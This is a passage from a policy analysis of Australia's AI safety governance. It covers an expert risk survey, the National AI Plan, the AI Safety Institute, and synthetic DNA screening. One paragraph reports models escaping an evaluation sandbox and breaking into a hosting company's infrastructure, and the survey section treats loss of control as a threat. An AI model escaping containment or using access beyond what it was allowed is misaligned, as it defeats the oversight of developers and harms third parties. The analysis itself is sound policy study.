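The weakest part of the study is the choice of experts. According to Australians for AI Safety, they came from top universities, law firms and AI labs. The submission says their expertise covered AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Good Ancestors did not explain how it recruited them in the press release, the article or the submission. The press release quotes three outside contributors to the report: the head of AI safety at a non-profit, an AI governance researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a philosopher at the Australian National University. People who choose to work on AI safety probably worry about it more than other specialists do, and people who think the subject is overblown are less likely to fill in a survey about it.

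This could affect some results more than others. If all 64 experts answered, 93 per cent is about 60 people, and only a very lopsided selection could produce that figure if most experts in the field disagreed. The likelihood ratings are more sensitive to who was selected. About 52 per cent of the experts put the likelihood of open-weight misuse at 55 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent for unauthorised actions. That difference of about three people puts open-weight misuse in the "likely" band and unauthorised actions in the band below.

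A larger survey produced similarly high estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Queensland and elsewhere consulted 272 international experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which the same people answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that these experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. So the Australian panel was not unusually pessimistic for people who study AI risk. But the larger survey doesn't fully answer the objection about selection, since it also relied on AI experts.

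Any panel would have had little past data to work from. In August 2025 there was no history of AI systems escaping their developers and killing people, so the experts had to rely heavily on judgement, and their estimates for loss of control varied widely. The median was 10 to 20 per cent, but nearly a fifth of the experts put the chance at 55 per cent or more. For weapons and cyber attacks, the experts also had to guess at attackers' intentions, which the intelligence agencies study in secret.

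LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment during an internal cyber security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The survey's definition of loss of control was broad enough to include a model that gets past its containment. The incident makes the threat harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of nine deaths in Australia, which the experts had to estimate.

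### Borrowing British risks as a yardstick

To put estimates such as 10 to 20 per cent in context, The Strategist compared the threats with those in Britain's national risk assessment, noting that Australia has none of its own. It concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, that other AI threats resembled attacks on critical infrastructure or large chemical and biological attacks, and that all five exceeded traditional concerns such as terrorism on public transport.

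The comparison with a pandemic is correct but limited. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic has a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a catastrophic impact, so loss of control would fall in the same likelihood and impact bands. But the catastrophic band has no upper limit. The British scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, whereas the survey's catastrophic band begins just above 1,000 deaths. The death tolls of two risks in the same bands could therefore differ by a factor of hundreds.

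The British and Australian severity labels do not match either. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" British risk may involve as many as 200 deaths. The Australian survey used "significant" for that many deaths and "moderate" for 9 to 40. This mismatch undermines the claim that every AI threat exceeds terrorism. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary by a professional body for business continuity, lists terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places among the most likely British risks of moderate impact. Fewer than half of the Australian experts expected either of the two agent threats to reach 41 deaths or $200 million. The survey does not show that those threats are worse than a bombing, though they may be more frequent.

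The different time periods also distort the comparison. Britain would judge the malicious use of dangerous capabilities over two years, while the survey used five. If the yearly risk is constant, a 40 to 50 per cent chance over five years becomes roughly 18 to 24 per cent over two. That moves the threat from Britain's highest likelihood category, which starts at 25 per cent, to the one British officials call "highly unlikely".

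A more basic mismatch is that Good Ancestors used the British scales on AI, which the British government had decided to measure differently. Britain treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method instead of listing it as its own risk in the register. Departments must then show how AI makes the sudden emergencies on the register more likely or more damaging. The Australian crisis framework also sorts events by their effects.

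There is still a case for a national assessment. Britain requires a named department to take responsibility for each risk on its register, defend its estimate to outsiders and update it. Without a published Australian equivalent, nobody outside government can check whether officials consider loss of control more or less pressing than a long power failure, or which department made that judgement. Good Ancestors offered its scenarios and method to regulators and security agencies so that they could repeat the exercise. Officials with access to intelligence could produce better estimates than the 64 experts did.

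### Is nobody in charge of general-purpose AI?

According to the Strategist article, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, is the best body to deal with AI in a medical device, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority is the best one for AI in an aircraft. The article contrasts these cases with general-purpose models, which have no such regulator.

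The experts rated five threats that cut across sectors, and none of their published answers concerns how well the TGA or the aviation authority is doing. Sadler said in the press release that nobody disputed that these regulators were best placed, which is probably true, but a well-placed regulator can still be short of staff, expertise or powers.

Sadler also said that "the experts found that no one is in charge" of the broader risks. The ratings alone don't show this, because a department may be responsible for a threat even if the measures against it are inadequate. Better evidence is that AI models had nothing comparable to the oversight in other sectors. As Good Ancestors later pointed out, the TGA monitors harmful events involving medical devices, aviation companies must report serious incidents to the transport safety investigator, and the consumer regulator can start a recall of an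 unsafe product.

Several departments and agencies already had part of the task in September 2025, so it was too sweeping to say that no one was responsible. But Australia lacked a public body to test the most capable models, and it had no body with the power to make developers act on the results. The government moved to fill the first gap two months later, when it announced the AI Safety Institute.

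The government's confidence in existing law is easier to justify for some of the five threats than for others. An Australian business can test an unreliable agent, supervise it or refuse to buy it, and already has legal duties to its customers. But it can do very little about a fault deep inside a foreign company's model. Sadler compared making businesses responsible for such faults to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The Gradient Institute (2025), a research organisation, made a similar distinction in its response to the Productivity Commission, accepting that the commission's approach could work well for some forms of AI. It argued that advanced AI was different because it was general-purpose and nobody could be sure how its abilities would develop.

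Putting somebody in charge would not necessarily give Australia much influence over those developers. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, a later commentary from ADM+S, the research centre that had given evidence to the audit committee, argued that Australia has little regulatory weight in AI because it is not a major producer. This may partly explain why loss of control had the worst rating. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, it is hard to think of any Australian measure that would have prevented it, and the 93 per cent figure does not distinguish measures the government had neglected from those it could never have taken. An Australian body could still have assessed the danger beforehand, arranged a contact at the laboratory, and planned how to cut off the model's access to Australian systems.

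## October to December 2025: the government maps AI harms and publishes the National AI Plan

Six weeks after The Strategist published the survey results, the industry department asked the other portfolios which AI harms their laws covered. It wanted the answers for a report to Cabinet. Emails that the Department of Home Affairs later released under freedom of information law show how officials went about this and what they were allowed to leave out.

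### One week to map the harms

The acting head of the industry department's AI governance branch sent the request on the afternoon of Friday 24 October 2025 and wanted replies by noon the next Friday, which left about four and a half working days. The aim was to identify who "may be responsible for known AI harms" as of that month. The procedure had five steps:

1. The industry department supplied a taxonomy, which sorted harms into broad types such as "political" and "rights", with specific harms under each. Deepfakes used for online harassment were one example of a specific harm.
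2. One contact in each portfolio consulted its agencies and regulators, listed the known harms within the portfolio's remit and placed them in the taxonomy.
3. Beside each harm, the portfolio described it and named the relevant "instruments". These could be Acts, regulations, codes of practice, enforceable standards, ministerial directions or official guidance with regulatory weight.
4. The portfolio marked any harm or instrument that a current or planned review would cover.
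5. The industry department compiled the replies.

The definition of an AI harm covered any bad outcome, intended or not, that arose directly or indirectly from what an AI system did or produced. It included harms that predate AI if AI had made them larger or more severe, so a bank fraud that relied on a cloned voice would qualify.

The Department of Finance, which helped run the exercise, sent out a worked example on the Wednesday. The industry department sent answers to common questions that afternoon, so some of the most important instructions arrived less than two days before the deadline. By then Home Affairs had sent its agencies a draft spreadsheet to correct and acknowledged "the scale and vagueness of the request" in an accompanying note. Home Affairs returned the portfolio's combined answer at 11:56 on the Friday, four minutes before the deadline.

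### Known harms, and no search for gaps

According to the answer sheet, the report would give the government "visibility of how existing laws address AI-related risks" and was "not a gap analysis". Officials who thought no law covered a particular harm could discuss it with the industry or finance departments. The exercise was therefore not the review the Productivity Commission had requested.

The sheet also told agencies they were "not expected to consider future AI harms". They could include a harm that had occurred overseas if they thought it relevant to Australia, but they had to note that they knew of no Australian case.

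These limits made sense because officials have to know which laws exist before they can find what is missing, and a week is barely enough time to identify the existing laws. If every agency had also listed what AI might do in the future, the result would have been long and mostly speculative. The department described the map as a first version that it could build on.

The limits matter much more for national security than for consumer protection. Regulators can learn a lot from faulty chatbots already in use, but governments try to stop biological attacks before any occur. By October 2025, neither loss of control nor the misuse of dangerous capabilities had killed large numbers of people anywhere, so an agency that followed the instructions had little reason to list such a catastrophe.

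Sorting laws by harm could also produce a complete spreadsheet that shows none of the gaps in powers. For example, a portfolio might enter "AI-assisted hacking" and correctly name the criminal offence of hacking, but that offence may give nobody the power to make a developer restrict the model that the hacker used. Under the released instructions, portfolios identify the relevant law but are not asked whom it binds, or which body would assess the risk or lead the response.

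GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes a more demanding kind of mapping, from research on AI agents that interact with one another. For each risk, the researchers identified who might be able to apply a given control and where nobody currently could.

### Home Affairs' reply

Home Affairs consulted seven agencies for its answer, including ASIO, the federal police and the National Emergency Management Agency. It thought almost any AI harm could involve the portfolio because of its general purpose, which it described as protecting the country from crises and threats to national security and the border.

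The department warned against treating its answer as exhaustive or authoritative. It said other officials should not use the answer for any other purpose without asking the portfolio again, or publish it without approval. It also said that legal and specialist teams had not reviewed the answer, so it was not legal advice or a gap analysis.

These statements are reasonable after a week's work, but they mean that the department responsible for national security policy described its AI responsibilities to the compilers of a Cabinet report without having its lawyers check the description.

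The public cannot see the description itself, because Home Affairs released the covering emails but not the completed spreadsheet. Officials also blacked out many passages on the grounds that they would reveal Cabinet business or internal deliberations. These include answers to three questions agencies were likely to ask: whether they could report harms classified above the "Protected" level, what to do if the taxonomy did not suit their work, and whether they could get more time. Also blacked out are a Home Affairs director's personal suggestions on how to frame the report, offered on 3 November while the industry department was compiling it.

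So it is not publicly known which harms Home Affairs claimed, which laws it cited, whether another portfolio claimed the same harms, or whether anybody took up the invitation to discuss gaps. Officials may have found serious gaps and told ministers about them in confidence.

The mapping and the National AI Plan reached the industry minister's advisers at about the same time. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) include one from 9 November 2025 with an edited draft of the plan attached and the subject line "Draft AI Plan and Regulatory Mapping documents". The subject line does not show whether the mapping changed the plan. If ministers took the mapping as evidence that existing law was sufficient, they were relying on an exercise that had not tested whether the law was sufficient.

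### Existing law in place of the guardrails

The government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. Its three goals are to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* noted that, under the third goal, existing law replaced the mandatory guardrails the government had been exploring a year earlier.

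Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called it "a major reversal". The description seems fair, although the government had never introduced a bill. An interviewer reminded Tim Ayres, Husic's successor as industry minister, that Husic had said in January 2025 that he was in the final stages of developing mandatory rules. Ayres replied that he was building on Husic's work. The new AI Safety Institute arguably continued that work, but the plan dropped the part that would have put binding duties on developers.

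In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources sets out how the government should fix gaps in the law. If a regulator finds that a law in its field falls short, it reports the gap to the AI Safety Institute, which advises ministers and departments. The responsible department can then propose a change.

Besides the regulators' knowledge of their sectors, the government gave other reasons for this design:

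- Targeted changes to the law can deal with a specific harm, such as apps that create fake nude images, and the government can make more of them as the technology changes.
- Businesses that are unsure who is liable when AI goes wrong are slower to adopt it, and it helps them to learn how familiar laws apply.
- Consistency with other countries' rules reduces friction for trade and investment.

When another interviewer asked whether he had avoided an AI Act for fear of scaring off investors, Ayres denied it. He said the government had decided against one mainly because this was "the right approach to keeping Australians safe", as the law already applied to AI. The government clearly wanted investment too, and his launch announcement said it had helped bring about private investments that could grow to more than $100 billion, but this is consistent with his explanation.

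Good evidence supports that belief in some fields. A Treasury review found that Australians had the same consumer protections for AI products as for other products, and recommended only minor clarifications. Other reviews covered health care, medical software, copyright and privacy. In each of these areas, a known regulator or department deals with fairly well understood harms. The plan lists no comparable review of whether existing law could stop a general-purpose model from helping someone attack Australia.

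The process for reporting gaps has a similar bias. The medicines regulator is well placed to notice that its rules do not fit a new diagnostic tool, but when a problem falls between two regulators, each may assume it is the other's responsibility. The government partly guarded against this by giving the institute the task of watching for risks that others had missed.

The plan's measures of success largely leave out security. The government said it would monitor AI adoption, skills and responsible practices, using data from the national statistics bureau, the jobs and skills agency, and two publications that track the spread of AI and the growth of the local industry. These sources suit an economic plan, but they would not show whether the country had become better prepared for an AI-assisted attack.

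The government did say it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, and in 2026 it changed course. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, Ayres answered questions about the prime minister's promise to legislate national AI standards. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported in November that Albanese planned a new AI safety regulator.

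### Security agencies and their separate arrangements

The plan does not cover most of the security agencies' work on AI. According to a notice on its copyright page, it "remains distinct from" the dedicated arrangements of the national security, defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The 2023 consultation and the 2024 guardrails proposal had made similar distinctions.

The plan warns that AI will probably worsen existing national security risks and "create new and unknown threats". The Nightly reported the warning under the headline *Government plan raises fears AI will exacerbate national security challenges*. The mapping exercise a month earlier had covered only known harms.

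The plan assigns the most serious risks to Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI, and the plan gives three examples of this work: helping to strengthen critical infrastructure, cooperating with other countries on AI security, and coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI. The plan also leaves the security agencies to work with foreign partners on emerging threats, including the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work).

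The three examples are useful work, but they do not make clear how far the lead role extends, including whether Home Affairs or the industry department should approach a developer whose new model turns out to be dangerous. Home Affairs knows more about who might misuse the model, but the industry department has a closer relationship with the company.

Classified arrangements may answer such questions, at least about who does what inside government. They can assign one agency to assess a danger and another to telephone the developer. But they cannot give either agency power over the developer, because that generally takes an Act of Parliament, and Acts are public.

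The plan set no date for the promised work on how the Crisis Management Framework should treat AI-related harms. In the meantime, the existing framework would apply to major AI incidents.

### The AI Safety Institute and its mistaken reputation as an enforcer

A week before the plan came out, Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, announced a new body to evaluate what AI could do, share information and support timely action on the risks. (Andrew Charlton was the assistant minister for technology.)

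Several early reports said the institute would have powers that it has never had. Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, written for the AAP news agency, said it would coordinate the country's AI rules and ensure that businesses did not break them. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* also said it would ensure that companies complied with the law, as did the headline of techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

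The reporters were following the government, which had spoken of giving the institute the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week later, the plan more accurately said that the institute would advise existing regulators so that those regulators could ensure compliance. An internal briefing of February 2026, which the industry department released with *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), confirms that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body". It "has no statutory powers", so it cannot enter a laboratory, demand a document, fine a company or delay the release of a model.

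It is also less separate from government than the word "institute" suggests. It is a branch of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, and its staff are ordinary public servants. The February briefing divides the work among four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and looks for signs of harm.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does research on them.
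- AI Risk Advisory gives advice to agencies and regulators and leads dealings with outside experts and the intelligence community.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government and tracks what other bodies have done about the risks they are responsible for.

This structure deals with part of the problem that the crisis framework leaves open. The institute studies both "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build models and what the models can do, and the "downstream" harms that people experience. Someone in government is therefore responsible for understanding the cause of an AI incident and for talking to the agencies that understand attackers. The institute is also supposed to help ensure that other bodies don't overlook risks. But if its fourth team finds that a regulator has done nothing about a serious risk, it can only report this and try to persuade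 the regulator to act.

The arrangement also replaced a more independent source of advice. The government had planned an advisory body with members from civil society, industry and universities, and had set aside $21.6 million for it and the National AI Centre. According to Startup Daily, the department later said that "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed" and that it would instead rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultation and the new institute. Public servants can give frank advice, and Ayres told senators he had no doubts about his department's, but they usually give it in private.

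### Money and staff

The mid-year budget update of December 2025 gave the institute $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* gives the same figures. Funding for the first four years averages about $7.5 million a year. At a Senate hearing in 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked why the sum was so much smaller than in comparable countries. In *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson put the British institute's budget at $120 million a year and the Canadian one's at $50 million over five years.

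Britain was spending about 16 times as much as Australia, with about two and a half times the population. The gap with Canada was much smaller. Ayres called the Australian sum a "substantial investment" and said the institute would grow stronger over time. He pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside government departments.

An institute that mainly interprets other countries' tests for Australian regulators might manage on $7.5 million a year, but one that tests each major model for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking would probably struggle. Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work for the air force and became the institute's head in 2026, told a forum that the institute would address both immediate harms to Australians and frontier risks. ADM+S's *Red warning light*, a commentary on the forum, doubted that the budget would cover both, and Pearls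 and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argued for as much as $100 million a year.

The government has been less forthcoming about staff numbers. Ayres did not give a figure when an interviewer asked in November 2025, and the released part of the February briefing contains none. The department was still recruiting at the time of the Senate hearing.

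### Access to models, and the institute's record to December 2026

The institute can download and test open-weight models without permission, and it can test closed models that are on public sale much as a customer would. It needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release or to see the developer's own safety findings.

Australia's first step towards getting that consent was an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute on capabilities and risks, including those relevant to national security. It is a statement of intent with no legal effect and does not mention access to models before release.

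Anthropic described the agreement more generously, saying it would share findings on new capabilities and take part in joint evaluations. It said this mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where governments had benefited from early access. Australia may well receive the same treatment, and a company that wants good relations with governments has reason to provide it. But the Australian Government could not enforce the agreement if Anthropic changed its mind, or use it to obtain anything from a competitor.

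The institute also made agreements with its foreign counterparts. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) dates from March. An agreement with Britain followed in May. It covers shared testing practices and joint research on measuring and managing risks, according to Capital Brief's *Australia and UK governments ink agreement on AI safety and security*. The British agreement may help the small institute more than a modest budget increase would, because the British body has far more money for testing.

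Progress on the institute's own testing is hard to judge. In November 2025 the department told its ministers that in-house testing of frontier models would be running by 30 April 2026. The February briefing still gave an April date, but officials blacked out its account of progress. On 25 May, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established". Testing may still have started on time, because a laboratory can begin work before the organisation around it is complete.

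By the middle of 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute had its own technical specialists and worked with ASD and CSIRO, the national science agency. Its *About us* page refers to agreements with more than one frontier AI laboratory. It also lists international exercises in which Australia helped to test how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. Several countries' institutes run these exercises together, mainly to improve testing methods, and Australia belonged to their network before it had an institute. The exercises are a reasonable way for a new body to gain experience. The page lists no model that the institute had tested by itself, and no case in which its findings had led a developer or regulator to act.

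## Biological risks: AI, synthetic DNA and the agencies that share the task

The AI Safety Institute can test whether a model gives dangerous advice about biology, but other portfolios control the materials needed to act on that advice. Most of those controls are older than the models. In May 2026 a group of experts and campaigners proposed that the agriculture department use one of them in a new way, by allowing imports of synthetic DNA only from companies that check their orders. The proposal is a useful test of the government's approach to AI because it relies on an existing regulator using an existing law.

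### Why AI worries biosecurity experts

Few people have ever had the expertise to make a biological weapon, and that scarcity has been a form of protection. A general-purpose AI model may weaken that protection by answering questions that used to need a specialist. The 64 experts surveyed in 2025 made this threat their top priority. In October 2026 Britain's Cabinet Office also warned, in *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, that capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity".

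In their letter, which the industry department (DISR) later released under freedom of information law, the Australian campaigners cited a study in which an AI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also cited a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, only 3 per cent of which had any safeguards. The study tested answers to questions, so it does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work, which takes practical skill as well as materials.

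Materials are also easier to control than knowledge. Laboratories routinely order DNA and RNA, known together as nucleic acids, from companies that make them to match a sequence the customer sends. Researchers use them to develop vaccines, improve crops and study disease, but somebody could also use them to construct a pathogen. To screen an order, the supplier checks it for "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, before filling it. If the supplier finds one, it verifies that the customer is legitimate and records the transfer, as American health officials recommend in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

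Several of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, but not every company does. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current checks against lists of known sequences as uneven. In a statement on AI and biology, the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) expressed concern that AI could help people get around screening altogether. Screening can therefore make misuse harder, but it can't replace disease surveillance or vaccines.

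### One order, several departments

A researcher in Melbourne could use a commercial AI model to plan work that involves ordering synthetic DNA from an overseas company, with a sequence that matches part of a dangerous virus. Almost everyone who places such an order has a good reason, so the law has to provide a way to identify the rare exceptions without blocking the other orders.

Australian law does not require the overseas company to check the sequence or the customer. The agriculture department is the first Australian body that can intervene, because the DNA has to cross the border. Under the Biosecurity Act 2015, importers need a permit for synthetic material that matches sequences from microorganisms and infectious agents, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid*. They generally don't need one if it matches animal or plant sequences. Officials assess what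 the material codes for and how the laboratory will use it, and they can restrict that use or require a secure facility.

An official acting for the Director of Biosecurity signs the permit, which can be broad. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry (2025) issued one for animal genetic material that covered imports from "various countries". The permit system also depends a good deal on importers describing their orders honestly, whereas the supplier sees the sequence itself.

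Once the DNA reaches the laboratory, two schemes in the health portfolio may apply. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator oversees "live and viable" genetically modified organisms, according to its *Fire Ant baits are not GMOs* (2025), so it does not oversee DNA in a tube. The regulator told other agencies at a workshop that its Act covers defined activities with modified organisms, the accreditation of organisations and the certification of containment facilities. The Act does not regulate specific materials, actors or laboratories, according to records that the Department of Home Affairs released. The government has proposed widening the Act's definitions to include organisms made through synthetic biology, and the health department has sought views on changes in its *Consultation questions on the proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*. Even with the wider definitions,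 the regulator would oversee organisms and not the earlier sale of DNA.

The other health scheme, under the National Health Security Act 2007, covers security-sensitive biological agents. Organisations that handle agents on an official list must report them and keep them secure. The scheme would probably apply to the Melbourne laboratory only if it held or made a listed agent.

Defence administers export controls, including those under the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012. It could require the laboratory to get a permit before sending controlled material or technical information abroad, but these controls do not cover a parcel coming into Australia.

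The police have the strongest powers. The Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 makes it an offence to develop or acquire biological agents for anything but peaceful purposes, and terrorism law covers preparations for an attack. The Australian Federal Police could investigate the researcher, ASIO could gather intelligence, and Home Affairs would advise on policy. But they all need a reason to suspect the researcher, and an ordinary-looking order does not provide one. A supplier that screens its orders might notice something odd and report it, which could help the police use the powers they already have.

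The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade manages Australia's obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. It also works through the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate their export controls. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening is consistent with the treaty because it controls access to prohibited material without hampering peaceful research. The paper recommends that governments recognise this explicitly and align their domestic rules. The department could negotiate such an understanding, but it has no power over the Melbourne order.

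Nobody in this chain has clear authority over the AI model. If the model had given the researcher dangerous help, the police could seek records about the suspect, but the developer could refuse any other request, as in the example of the hacked hospital.

In this example, controlling the model would probably require a new law, but the agriculture department may already have the power to deal with the unscreened sale.

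### The letter to the agriculture minister

More than 125 people made that argument to Julie Collins, the minister for agriculture, fisheries and forestry, on 4 May 2026. The signatories of the letter that DISR released included Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank; the philosopher Toby Ord; the federal MP Kate Chaney; and an Anthropic employee. There were also students, teachers and members of the public, as well as staff of Good Ancestors, so the total is a poor measure of expert opinion. The signatories made three recommendations:

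1. Every import permit for synthetic nucleic acids should require the importer to use a supplier that screens orders and verifies customers who request sequences of concern. Officials should have a way to check that suppliers comply.
2. The department should give priority to applicants for higher-risk permits when it applies its "fit and proper person" test, a government background check, and should publish criteria for using it.
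3. The department should review the whole system with other agencies, including the AI Safety Institute. The review should cover DNA made within Australia and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

The signatories argued that the first change needed no new legislation. The Director of Biosecurity can already attach conditions to import permits, and Australia has committed itself to keeping biosecurity risks very low. In their view, scientific evidence now gives officials reasonable grounds to treat unscreened synthetic DNA as an unacceptable risk under the Biosecurity Act. They also pointed out that the government's National AI Plan makes regulators responsible for AI-related harms in their own fields.

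The legal argument is plausible. The Department of Agriculture already accepts that synthetic nucleic acid presents the same biosecurity risk as natural material and "must be regulated in the same manner", and it sets permit conditions according to the intended use. But the proposed condition would be less usual because it concerns how a foreign company treats its customers. Officials would need a way to verify that a company screens properly. An import condition also would not cover DNA made in Australia, which is presumably why the signatories asked for a review as well.

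They expected the cost to be low, since suppliers screen orders digitally before dispatch and can use free software. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. A Scott Weathers is also among the signatories. Any such ratio depends heavily on a guess about how often a rare attack would happen. If the main suppliers already screen orders, most Australian laboratories should pay little extra. Those that buy from cheaper companies outside the voluntary system would see a larger increase.

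No public reply from Collins or announcement of a screening condition has come to light. The department's guidance on importing nucleic acid, last updated in May 2023, does not mention screening by suppliers. The letter also went to the prime minister, the attorney-general and the ministers for industry, home affairs, health and foreign affairs, which suggests how many portfolios had an interest. Only Collins was asked to decide, but the health minister may also have needed to agree to some changes, because the agriculture and health ministers share responsibility for biosecurity law.

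### The group that Home Affairs coordinates

The government already had a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI that could discuss the problem. Heavily redacted records from the Department of Home Affairs appear to come from this group's meetings. They show that the agriculture, industry and foreign affairs departments took part in the discussions, along with the gene technology regulator, Defence's science organisation and CSIRO.

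At one workshop, officials agreed on an approach they called "Protect and Promote", under which regulation should deal with risk without holding back science or an industry that earns Australia important revenue. They thought that industry generally complied well with the rules, and that current regulation offered "a certain level of protection for now" but might need adjusting later. All the agencies undertook to watch for developments. This is a reasonable case for waiting, but the readable parts of the records don't show who would decide when to stop waiting.

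At a meeting recorded in a document dated 30 January 2026, the agriculture department told the group that most "traditional" DNA companies had a strong record of screening voluntarily, but that falling costs had brought new companies into the market. Officials blacked out the rest of that sentence, but what remains shows that the department was aware of a likely weakness in voluntary screening at least three months before Collins received the letter. Members also asked whether keeping a store of genetic material in Australia could reduce the risk from growing imports.

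In the same record, the two departments disagreed, or at least differed in emphasis, about what other countries were doing. The agriculture department raised the American and European preference for education over more burdensome rules. Home Affairs reported that the American administration was encouraging friendly countries to consider screening, with varying degrees of compulsion. Home Affairs could raise this as coordinator, but the agriculture department kept the power to change import permits.

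### Screening rules in the United States and Britain

Governments can promote screening in broadly three ways: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and a law that binds everyone. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares them. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a presidential order later made screening a condition of federal funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Trump's order of May 2025 set that approach aside and left the rules uncertain for well over a year.

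The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

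Private laboratories that take no federal money remain outside it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening further, and industry support is strong. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for a screening law in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to want their competitors to do the same, but this isn't a reason to reject the law.

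Biosecurity experts gave the new policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it would make misuse harder but found some of its terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the shift to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work.

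In Britain, screening of synthetic DNA is still voluntary under the technology department's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (DSIT, 2024). A minister confirmed this in February 2026 and said the department was monitoring the guidance's use (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August, ministers were considering a law that would make suppliers check their customers and report worrying orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

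Britain has been clearer than Australia about who does what. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July progress report, names at least one lead body for each of 15 goals. For example, the Home Office leads on the border and the technology department leads on responsible innovation. But the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department within weeks of the report, so a list of lead bodies can go out of date quickly.

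The American rules may help Australia even if Collins does nothing. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, and Australian laboratories buy from some of the same companies. New suppliers that do not sell to federally funded Americans, the ones that worried the agriculture department, would not have this incentive. But if NIST's certification scheme works, Australian officials could require certification in import permits instead of inspecting foreign suppliers themselves.

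## Cyber attacks and critical infrastructure: capable agencies with little power over AI developers

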